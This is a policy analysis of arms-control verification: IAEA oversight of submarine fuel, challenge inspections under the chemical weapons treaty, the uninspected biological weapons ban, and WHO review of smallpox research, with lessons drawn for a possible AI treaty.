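The risk from submarine fuel depends both on how enriched it is and on whether the country can enrich uranium itself. Australia will hold uranium that could be used in a bomb almost directly, but it will be inside a welded reactor, and Australia has no enrichment plant. Brazil's low-enriched fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil has the plants to do that. Inspectors therefore have to watch the submarines in Australia and the enrichment plants in Brazil.

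### What the IAEA's Board did in September and November 2026

South Korea gave formal notice on 2 September that it wanted to start talks on a safeguards arrangement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board about the notice on 7 September, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The notice committed neither side to any terms.

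Three days later the Board argued about Australia's part in AUKUS, which China has repeatedly placed on the agenda. The 2025 concept note counted seventeen appearances at the Board and the IAEA's annual General Conference since November 2021. Britain's reply for the three partners, published as FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), calls China's item politically motivated and a waste of the Board's time. It also confirms that Australia had not yet agreed an arrangement with the IAEA's staff, so the Board had nothing to approve or reject.

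The IAEA meanwhile used its strongest measure against Iran, reporting it to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Board met again from 18 to 20 November. *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026), a preview by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, lists separate agenda items on the naval plans of Australia, Brazil and South Korea, and another on AUKUS transfers. The Board's meetings are closed to the press. It did discuss Grossi's first report on South Korea, which the IAEA made public on 19 November. *한국 핵추진잠수함에 IAEA 첫 긍정 평가”... 협력에 ‘만족’, 남은 과제는?* (함, 2026) reports that the IAEA was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation and found that it had met its duty to declare its plans.

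This assessment covered South Korea's openness so far, not a method for checking submarine fuel. The two sides have yet to work out that method and will continue negotiating in 2027. A South Korean official quoted by 이 (2026), in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*, called the report a good start.

Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA reported years of undeclared South Korean experiments, including enrichment and plutonium separation, and called the failure to declare them a matter of serious concern. Since 2007, however, the IAEA has concluded every year that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Participants at China's workshops asked how the IAEA could word that conclusion once some of the material is inside a warship, and the answer is unclear.

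### China's figure of 160 weapons

China's case against AUKUS starts with the amount of uranium. The summary of a workshop it held in May 2024, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2024), estimates that the submarines will use 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive. The calculation is then

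4,000 kg ÷ 25 kg = 160 weapons' worth.

The figure of 160 weapons is slightly too high, because the IAEA's definition counts only the uranium-235 in the material. At 93% to 97% purity, 4 tonnes contain 3,720 to 3,880 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 149 to 155 weapons. The correction hardly affects China's argument. Inspectors ordinarily try to detect the loss of a single significant quantity, and if the 4 tonnes cover all eight submarines, each would carry about 500 kilograms, or roughly 20 significant quantities.

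But China's figure measures only what Australia could make if it diverted everything. To get at the fuel, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut through the hull and remove a highly radioactive reactor core. It would then need facilities to extract the uranium, which it has promised not to build. Britain and the United States would probably notice that a submarine was out of service long before any inspector did. In the earlier model, the figure estimates L, the size of the possible loss, and does not help to estimate p, its probability.

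### Did the drafters foresee this use or leave a gap?

Britain argued in its September speech that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion and that the IAEA's model agreement provides for it. Britain also argued that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level, as long as they are not for weapons and comply with the relevant inspection agreements.

The treaty's wording supports this. Article III(2), reproduced in a United Nations conference paper (2000), forbids members to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state "for peaceful purposes" unless the IAEA inspects it. The article doesn't mention supply for military purposes other than weapons, so read literally, it requires inspection of fuel for a power station but not of bomb-grade fuel for a warship.

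Rauf thinks such literal readings are the problem. He describes paragraph 14 as a "loophole" that negotiators created between 1970 and 1972, and expects it to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's accounting. Once inspectors stop following the material, they lose what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that shows a given item is still the one they measured. He also worries that each country that uses the exemption makes it easier for the next to do so. South Korea followed four years after Australia's announcement, which is some evidence for this, but South Korea also has a nuclear-armed neighbour and might have wanted nuclear-powered submarines anyway.

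China adds that the drafters did not foresee this transaction, in which two nuclear-weapon states hand weapons-grade fuel to an ally that has no nuclear weapons. The summary of its 2024 workshop contrasts AUKUS with countries that develop submarines themselves and use low-enriched fuel. The distinction is real, but it also suits China, because Australia's submarines would probably operate against China's navy. China runs its own nuclear submarines without inspection. These interests help explain why the AUKUS partners treat the objection as a rival's attempt to obstruct them, though they do not make the objection wrong.

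At the same workshop, other participants argued that paragraph 14 closes a loophole rather than opening one. The NPT itself requires inspection only of peaceful activities, so without the paragraph a state could declare that its uranium was for the navy without explaining further to the IAEA. Paragraph 14 requires the state to declare the quantity, renounce weapons use and eventually return the material to inspection. Both sides can be right, because the paragraph is stricter than having no rule for military material but looser than the rule for all other material.

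### Who approves an arrangement?

The model agreement requires "agreement with the Agency" but does not specify whether that means the Director General's staff or the Board. The difference matters politically because the staff negotiate in confidence with one state, while the Board includes that state's rivals.

The IAEA's glossary used to say that staff would submit any such arrangement to the Board for "prior approval", but the 2022 edition says only that they will report it to the Board. Participants at China's 2025 workshop raised concerns about the change, although they stressed that the glossary has no legal force. Grossi has promised to send Australia's arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", and the AUKUS partners deny that anyone will bypass the Board. Nobody has defined "appropriate action", which could mean a vote or simply that the Board takes note.

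Some participants in the 2024 workshop wanted the Board to decide by consensus. That would let any member, including China, delay Australia's submarines indefinitely. Leaving the decision to the staff would avoid this, but other states would then have to trust an arrangement whose details they might never see. In its speech, Britain defended that confidentiality as the right of every member, including those that now object to it.

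Even if the Board had to approve the arrangement, paragraph 14(c) would give it no authority to judge whether Australia should have the submarines. That makes the question of approval a little less important, but a majority opposed to the submarines could still find fault with the reporting schedule as a pretext.

### Could inspectors check a submarine without learning its secrets?

Both Grossi and the AUKUS partners describe stronger oversight than paragraph 14 requires. Australia's arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight", according to *Australias naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). Grossi said in Seoul in April 2026 that inspectors must be able to check that a submarine's nuclear material serves "as the engine for a submarine and nothing more than that", The Korea Times reported. Paragraph 14(c) gives the IAEA no right to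 insist on this check, because the agency's agreement to an arrangement cannot concern how the state uses the material. The state would have to offer it. Australia has good reasons to do so, since it wants the fuel and its neighbours' approval, but a less cooperative state could cite the text and offer less.

Rauf proposes a way to inspect the reactors in Australia's nuclear-powered submarines. Inspectors would measure the uranium before the supplier seals the reactor, then photograph and mark the sealed unit. While the submarine was in service, they would check tamper-proof seals on the reactor compartment during port visits, at least once a year. Before Australia returned the reactor after about 33 years, they would compare its markings with the original record. These checks could confirm that nobody had opened the reactor, and they would not reveal how fast, deep or quietly the submarine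 travels. Inspectors with security clearance would work in teams of three, with each member from a different country. For sensitive designs, Rauf suggests an information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors an answer without the underlying data.

The plan is plausible because inspectors would check a sealed object rather than the submarine's missions. But Britain and the United States would have to let them measure naval fuel at British and American plants, which the treaty doesn't require. Participants at China's 2025 workshop asked whether these suppliers would agree. The IAEA also has no experience with submarines, and its inspectors can't visit one on patrol, so they would learn of a broken seal only when the submarine returned to port.

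Inspectors need to do more than weigh the returned fuel. A reactor consumes uranium-235 as it runs, so the amount left depends on how heavily the submarine was used, which a navy keeps secret. Each time Brazil refuels, there is another chance to divert material, so Rauf proposes that inspectors be present to count the fuel elements that go in and come out.

These difficulties are manageable because uranium is a physical material. The same kilogram cannot be in a submarine and a bomb at once, and a state that removes some from a sealed reactor leaves less behind. Inspectors can therefore stop watching for a time and still learn something when the material returns. But model weights can be copied. An agency could return a model to inspection, identical to the version it had declared, while keeping a copy that it had fine-tuned for attack. Inspecting the returned model would not reveal the copy,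 so if an AI regime suspended inspection during military use, inspectors would need another way to find out what had happened.

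## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with defensive and secret work?

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each ban a whole class of weapons for every member, whereas the nuclear treaty lets five states keep a weapon that it denies to everyone else. But both conventions let members work with the same poisons and germs for protection, because it is hard to test a gas mask or a vaccine without them. A state can therefore describe a weapons programme as protective work. States doing honest protective work may also want to keep it secret.

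### When is a chemical a weapon?

Towns add chlorine to drinking water, and armies have used it to choke people in trenches and cellars, so a treaty can't simply ban it. Under Article II, which appears on the website of the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. There are four:

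- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

This purpose test covers poisons invented after governments wrote the treaty. A new nerve agent is a weapon from the day someone makes it, unless the maker has one of these purposes.

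Because people can lie about their intentions, the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, the authority that applies the treaty in India, describes this condition as a protection against abuse of the intent test. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it couldn't justify keeping a warehouse full of it.

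Munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as weapons in their own right. Sudan's army, for example, is accused of dropping chlorine bombs in the civil war. Sudan could justify owning the chlorine, but not a bomb for spreading it. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) quotes Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, who thought that photographs of adapted gas canisters showed a breach of the treaty "straight away".

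### Limits on the most dangerous chemicals

Schedule 1 of the treaty lists the chemicals with the strictest limits. They include sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin, which also appear in FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998). A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Part VI of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also limits where a country can make them:

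| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one "single small-scale facility" | research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | within the national limit of 1 tonne | yes |
| one additional facility | protective | 10 kg | yes |
| other facilities | research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | yes |
| small laboratories | research, medical, pharmaceutical | under 100 g each | no |

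The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about protective work than about medical work. A hospital laboratory may make 50 grams of a listed chemical without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory must declare its site before making any. The drafters evidently thought that those most likely to claim a protective purpose were also the most likely to misuse it.

The main facility also has limits on its equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not run continuously. A plant within these limits would be poorly suited to building a wartime arsenal, even if its owner's intentions changed.

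The state itself approves the facility. It must then send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins, and agree with the OPCW on how inspections will run. The OPCW's agreement covers inspection procedures, so the arrangement only slightly resembles a two-key system. As with the IAEA and submarine fuel, the OPCW can't refuse on the grounds that the country doesn't need a protective programme. Its inspectors have more to check than the IAEA would under paragraph 14. At the additional protective facility, they verify that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use.

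### How a challenge inspection works

Routine inspections cover sites a state has declared. If one member suspects another of hiding something elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection of any site under the other's control, including a military base. Under Article IX (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), the member sends the request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion.

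The inspection then goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to do so, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Wasil and colleagues give the Council's size as 41, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree.

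A finding against a state is harder to get than an inspection. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), the Council decides other matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members (28 votes). Fourteen members could therefore block a finding against an ally even if they had been unable to stop the inspection. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, also says the treaty does not make clear how far the Council's judgement takes precedence over those of individual states. Some negotiators thought each state would assess compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it.

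The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex gives it up to 36 hours after their arrival to bring them to an undeclared site. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, so the host must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. With the minimum notice, the host could have five days to prepare.

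Inspectors can watch the exits during much of that time, examine departing lorries, and sample air and soil near the boundary, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave. This limit matters less for chemicals than it would for AI, because chemical production needs bulky equipment and leaves traces, while someone could carry a set of model weights out in a pocket.

Once the team is inside, managed access lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may:

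- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

The host may also take measures necessary to protect national security, but it can't use them to conceal a violation. If it denies full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' suspicion in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let them look in from the doorway. A later section considers whether managed access could work in a data centre, where the file a state wants to keep secret may also be the evidence inspectors need.

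US rules limit the inspection itself to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles inspections of companies.

### Why has nobody requested one?

No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, according to sources cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and the accusations against Sudan had not led to one by September 2026. Members had suspicions, however. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war.

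In Syria, the OPCW used other tools, including fact-finding missions. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that the OPCW's investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. But years of pressure failed to bring Syria into compliance, and only a change of government made full cooperation likely.

In October 2025, Human Rights Watch urged members to support an investigation, including a challenge inspection (*Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, 2025). Several governments instead asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step under Article IX that requires an answer within ten days. The United States, which had concluded that Sudan used chemical weapons in 2024, imposed sanctions. Sudan set up its own committee, which found no evidence. The US ambassador replied that domestic mechanisms "are not a substitute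 for treaty compliance and independent verification" (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026).

The United States could have requested the inspection itself. Its reasons for not doing so are not public, but some possible ones can be inferred from the procedure. A request must include the information behind the accusation, which may come from spies. Chlorine also disperses quickly, so inspectors might find nothing two years after an attack, and the accused government would then present the result as proof of innocence. A state that often requests inspections may also face requests from others in return.

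Lack of money also constrains the OPCW. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. An international body that depends on its largest members for money may find it hard to refuse them.

Challenge inspections may still deter cheating, since a state that builds a secret plant risks having inspectors arrive within days. But that effect is impossible to measure, and it probably weakens each time a serious accusation is made and no state requests an inspection.

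### Can an American president turn inspectors away?

US law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a power the treaty doesn't mention. Section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, which Congress passed in 1998, applies to any facility in the United States and requires the President to determine only that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A possible threat is enough, and the President doesn't have to offer inspectors another way to resolve their suspicions.

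This is hard to reconcile with the treaty, under which each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The treaty itself protects national security through managed access, which lets a host cover a machine or close a room but still requires it to admit the inspectors and address their concern. A president who refused the whole inspection would be relying on a self-judging exception that other members never accepted. Under general treaty law, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

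The statute's opening words require any denial to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". A president could therefore read the section narrowly and use it only to close particular rooms or to refuse a request that was a pretext for spying. That reading would avoid a conflict, but the text doesn't require it. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide how to apply the section to one.

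The US rule on search warrants fits the treaty better, because the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. If a site's owner refuses consent, the government must get a criminal warrant from a judge, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. That standard would be hard to meet with only a foreign government's suspicion, and the judge would have only a few days to decide. If the judge refused, the United States would still have to find another way to answer the inspectors.

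US law therefore does not guarantee the OPCW the "unhindered, transparent access" that the American ambassador demanded from Sudan. The statute is a warning for an AI treaty, because it shows that a state can accept inspections during negotiations and then restore its exemption in the law that puts the treaty into effect.

### Police use of incapacitating chemicals

In October 2002, Russian special forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that 125 people died from its effects. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but doesn't define the term, which left open whether the treaty allowed such an operation.

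Ordinary tear gas meets the treaty's definition of a riot control agent because its effects disappear shortly after exposure. The chemicals at issue are more like anaesthetics, such as the opioid fentanyl. A doctor can adjust the dose for one patient, but nobody can control how much each person in a crowded hall breathes in. The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded in 2018 that such chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols.

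Opponents of this use also worried that a government could run a military programme under the label of police work, developing an incapacitating aerosol, building devices to spread it and training people to use it. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government assessment of other countries' compliance, links the American campaign for a decision partly to concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

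On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under this decision, aerosol use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) and passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it.

That was 89% of the votes for or against, well above the two-thirds needed, but only 44% of the treaty's 193 members. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, so opponents can still argue that the majority read a new rule into it. It came 19 years after the siege. An AI body with a list of permitted purposes would probably face similar disputes, and AI models change much faster than anaesthetics do.

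The members ruled out a method of delivery whatever the user's purpose, so they didn't have to judge whether a particular police force was sincere about its intent.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also has a purpose test. Article I bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, and protective work includes masks, detectors and shelters.

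The biological treaty's wording resembles the chemical treaty's, but it sets no limits on quantities, such as how much anthrax a defence laboratory may hold, and members have no duty to admit inspectors. The article also bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring weapons but does not mention research, so a state can do a good deal of work before anyone can say that it has crossed into development.

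Defensive biology can look offensive from outside because researchers often have to start by studying or reproducing the attack. Scientists need a modified germ to test whether a vaccine works against it. Engineers designing a detector for a cloud of spores need to know how spores travel and may have to produce such a cloud in a test chamber. A weapons programme would use much of the same equipment and many of the same staff. The remaining evidence of purpose is mostly in plans and orders, which governments classify.

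The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members by May 2025, according to VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that works on verification. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The treaty has been weak at detecting violations. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

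### Three American projects

In September 2001, The New York Times reported on three secret US projects that showed how far a state could go in work it justified as protective.

| Project | Agency | Work | Defensive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs | how well would such a weapon work? |
| Bacchus | a Pentagon agency | built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and made harmless bacteria in it | could terrorists do the same without attracting attention? |
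| Jefferson | the Pentagon's intelligence agency | planned to make a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described | would the American vaccine still protect soldiers? |

Each project had a plausible defensive reason. The Soviet programme had been real, and Russian scientists had published their work on the modified strain. Asking these questions is part of a defence ministry's job.

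But the three projects also covered much of what a weapons programme needs, namely a germ that might defeat a vaccine, a place to grow germs and a device to spread them. If American intelligence had found the same projects in Iran, it would hardly have accepted a defensive explanation without an inspection.

Clear Vision was the hardest to defend legally. The treaty's exception for protective purposes applies to germs and toxins, but a separate paragraph bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes, with no exception for testing. The CIA could argue that its copies had no hostile purpose, even though the Soviet original did. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the work was legal.

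The United States had also left the projects out of the declarations that members exchange each year to build confidence. No inspectors check these declarations, so other governments learned of the projects from a newspaper. Similarly, IDSA's *CBW Magazine* (2025), an Indian journal, describes a report that faults China's annual declarations for omitting work on biological agents with military applications.

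Defensive work can also be stolen or misused by an employee. Later in September 2001, someone began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, an entirely defensive programme supplied the material for an attack on the country it was protecting. A purpose test would not have caught this risk, because it examines only what the state intends.

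### The protocol that failed

Governments had spent most of the previous decade trying to add inspections to the biological treaty. Experts first examined possible methods, such as interviews, visual checks of equipment, audits and sampling. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, including some biodefence sites, and provided for visits to check the declarations and investigations of suspected violations.

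On 25 July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper report, the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats, because a weapons-maker can use ordinary equipment in a small building and clean it before inspectors arrive. He also said that inspections could reveal weaknesses in American biodefence and American companies' trade secrets, and that the United States feared the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

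The US pharmaceutical industry shared the concern about trade secrets and, Belfield notes, lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s. An inspector may want to examine the same valuable strain or production method that a company wants to keep secret.

Supporters of the draft, including European governments, answered that it could be useful without catching every cheat. Regular declarations and visits would make a hidden programme more expensive and riskier, and would let governments clear up misunderstandings. Supporters could also point to managed access, which the United States had already accepted for its chemical industry. Some critics added that the draft was weak partly because American negotiators had insisted on weakening it.

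The American argument about detection was serious, since Bacchus had shown how ordinary a germ factory could look. But the argument about secrecy was less convincing after September, because other members had good reason to ask about the projects that inspectors might have exposed. Inspections might even have helped the United States show that its work was defensive.

The United States could have used such proof in 2022, when Russia accused it of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States answered that it was supporting public health work. Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The accusation had little support, but there was no standing body of inspectors to examine it and publish a finding that both sides had agreed in advance to respect.

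### Verification since 2022

In December 2022 the members of the biological treaty set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification on the agenda for the first time since the protocol failed. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In December 2024 it nearly agreed to create new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, which are less contentious than inspections. The members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. Their final deadline is the treaty's next review conference, due no later than 2027.

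Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in IDSA's journal, think the biological weapons treaty is unlikely to become stronger in the near term. They argue that strengthening it, if a later opportunity arises, would require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a change for the United States, which had rejected the only full draft of an inspection system for the treaty, but the speech didn't describe how the AI system would work.

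AI could help with some of the job by comparing a laboratory's purchases, publications and satellite images. It might notice, for example, that an institute had bought far more equipment for growing microbes than its vaccine production needed. It would struggle more with a project like Bacchus, which used small amounts of ordinary equipment, or Jefferson, where a vaccine test and a weapons programme would start with the same strain. For those, someone would probably still have to visit the laboratory and question the staff.

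Governments would also have to trust the model. If one state trained it, others would suspect that it overlooked weapons work in that state's laboratories. Like the threat-assessment models described earlier, a model that reliably recognised weapons work could also meet a catastrophic-risk criterion. An international body might then have to approve a dangerous biology model to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

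### What the limits and inspections add

| | Chemical treaty | Biological treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Protective work | allowed | allowed |
| Numerical limits | one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals per country | none |
| Declarations | legally required, including for protective production | annual exchange without inspection |
| Routine inspections | yes | no |
| Inspection of a suspected site | any member can request one, though nobody has | no procedure of its own; members can complain to the Security Council |

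Both treaties cover ricin, a poison from castor beans, because it is a toxic chemical that comes from a living thing. If a defence laboratory makes ricin to test a detector, the chemical treaty requires it to declare the work and admit inspectors. If the laboratory grows anthrax for the same purpose, neither treaty requires an inspection. The difference comes from the history of the negotiations rather than the danger, since anthrax could kill far more people than ricin. Smallpox research needs international approval under a separate arrangement.

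The chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, has a better record than the biological weapons treaty, which does not. Members of the chemical treaty had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, under OPCW supervision. The Soviet Union violated the biological treaty on a large scale for years, and the treaty provided no way to detect it. But inspections may not account for all of the difference, because the chemical treaty came into force after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles already wanted to dispose of them. Inspections also did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty.

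Quantity limits suit chemicals better than germs. A tonne of nerve agent is more dangerous than a gram, but a few living spores can grow into a large stock within days, so limiting what a laboratory holds today does little to limit what it could hold next week. Model weights are more like germs in this respect because they are easy to copy.

An AI treaty that limited both purpose and quantity, as the chemical treaty does, would therefore have to measure quantity by something other than the number of copies, perhaps the computing power available to run the model or the number of people with access to it. Without such a limit, inspectors would have to rely on the signals agency's own account of why it wanted its flaw-finding model, and even a true account could be out of date a month later.

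## What does smallpox research show about international approval of national laboratories?

The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, but scientists who want to use live smallpox virus are supposed to get permission from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Only two laboratories may keep the virus, one run by the US government and the other by Russia's. A committee of outside experts reviews each project before it starts and has refused some, which makes the arrangement the closest working parallel to a two-key system.

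### How the virus came to be in two laboratories

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A WHO-led vaccination campaign ended natural infections in 1977, so any new outbreak would probably have to start in a laboratory. Tucker and Okutani (2004), in *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science*, describe how WHO then reduced the number of laboratories that held the virus. In 1979 its expert commission recommended that no more than four centres keep samples, and WHO asked all other laboratories to destroy theirs or hand them over. Most countries complied. By 1984 two collections remained, with about 300 samples at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and about 120 at an institute in Moscow.

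In 1994 the Russian government secretly moved its smallpox collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, and told WHO only afterwards. The move broke WHO's rules, but WHO could do nothing about it.

Neither collection was supposed to be permanent. A ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously in 1994 that the danger of keeping the virus outweighed its value to science, according to Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, set a date for destruction and then kept postponing it:

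| Year | The Assembly's decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | keep them until the end of 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | keep them until the research is finished, with no date |
| 2011 | reaffirm the goal of destruction, with no date |
| 2024 | keep them, and review the matter by 2029 |

### How a proposal gets approved

The 1999 resolution allowed research on the live virus "only with the agreement and under the control of WHO". It also created the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the scientific name for smallpox). A proposal goes through these steps:

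1. The scientists explain why they need live smallpox virus. Hutson, in *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by the head of CDC's poxvirus branch, says they should already have convincing results from related viruses. A request from the US drug regulator can also support their case.
2. A small group of specialists reviews the proposal's scientific merit and safety. The original group had five members, including one from each of the two laboratories. A coordinator put their questions to the applicants and wrote a report with recommendations.
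3. The full committee, with members from all of WHO's regions, assesses the project. Hutson says it votes every year on all live-virus work, so scientists have to keep justifying a project after it has started.
4. WHO's staff give the formal approval. They approved ten continuing projects in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).
5. The scientists do the work in the maximum-containment laboratory at CDC or Vector, even if they come from somewhere else, and report the results to the committee.

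In the early years, the specialists saw proposals before the scientists applied to national funding agencies. A refusal could stop a project before a government had committed money to it, and nobody had to back down in public. An AI body might similarly avoid some clashes by giving its opinion before the home state announced a decision.

The reviewers are not fully independent of the governments they review. WHO (2022) made the representatives of the two laboratories permanent, and several other members declared that they worked for their governments' agencies. The chair, David Ulaeto, works at a British defence laboratory. People who understand this virus and have no such ties would be hard to find, because few laboratories have ever been allowed to work with it.

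### Does a refusal bind a state?

WHO's 2019 report calls its rules on smallpox research recommendations, which member states are meant to put into their own guidelines or legislation. The rules are worded like laws (live-virus research "requires prior permission from WHO", and genetic engineering of the virus is "strictly prohibited"), but the report mentions no penalty for a state that ignores them. The 1999 resolution, quoted in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), asked the committee to "advise WHO".

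Tucker and Okutani write that WHO's decisions, apart from its International Health Regulations, are not legally binding, and that WHO has no power to enforce them. A WHO refusal therefore binds a state politically but not legally.

International approval has still mattered, mainly because the United States and Russia wanted the World Health Assembly to let them keep the virus. Tucker and Okutani argue that the Assembly would not have agreed without international review. A government that ignored a refusal would have weakened its case the next time the Assembly discussed destroying the virus.

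That pressure has limits. In the 1970s and early 1980s a British virologist made hybrids of smallpox and animal poxviruses, which later went to CDC with the rest of the British collection. By 2002 nobody had opened the vials for decades, and the committee recommended by consensus that CDC destroy them. US officials refused because they feared that giving up part of the collection would lead to new demands every year. CDC's scientists also thought the hybrids could still be useful for testing drugs. The vials were still in the freezer in 2004, and David Heymann of WHO admitted that WHO had "no mechanism for enforcing" its recommendation.

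WHO has therefore found it easier to withhold permission for an experiment than to make a government destroy something it already has. The same would probably be true of AI, which is a reason to hold the international review before the training run. Once the signals agency had its model, a foreign committee would have to persuade it to delete the weights.

### The dispute over genetic modification

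The most contested request came from John Huggins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who wanted to insert a gene for a green fluorescent protein into the smallpox virus. Infected cells would then glow, so researchers could quickly see whether a drug was working. The technique was already standard with other viruses, and there was no evidence that the gene would make smallpox more dangerous. But WHO's guidelines had banned genetic manipulation of the virus since 1994, and some committee members feared that one harmless change would open the way to harmful ones.

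In 2001 the committee asked for a risk analysis. Two years later it concluded that the experiment should go ahead if there were compelling reasons and the analysis showed that the gene would not alter the virus's biological properties. Its technical advisers added the condition that the scientists destroy all the modified virus afterwards.

The committee also considered the more controversial idea of putting smallpox genes into related viruses. The advisers would have allowed this for single genes, under high containment and after a risk analysis. Other members thought the issue went beyond the advisers' expertise. The committee referred the genetic engineering questions to other WHO experts for "final adjudication" (WHO, 2004).

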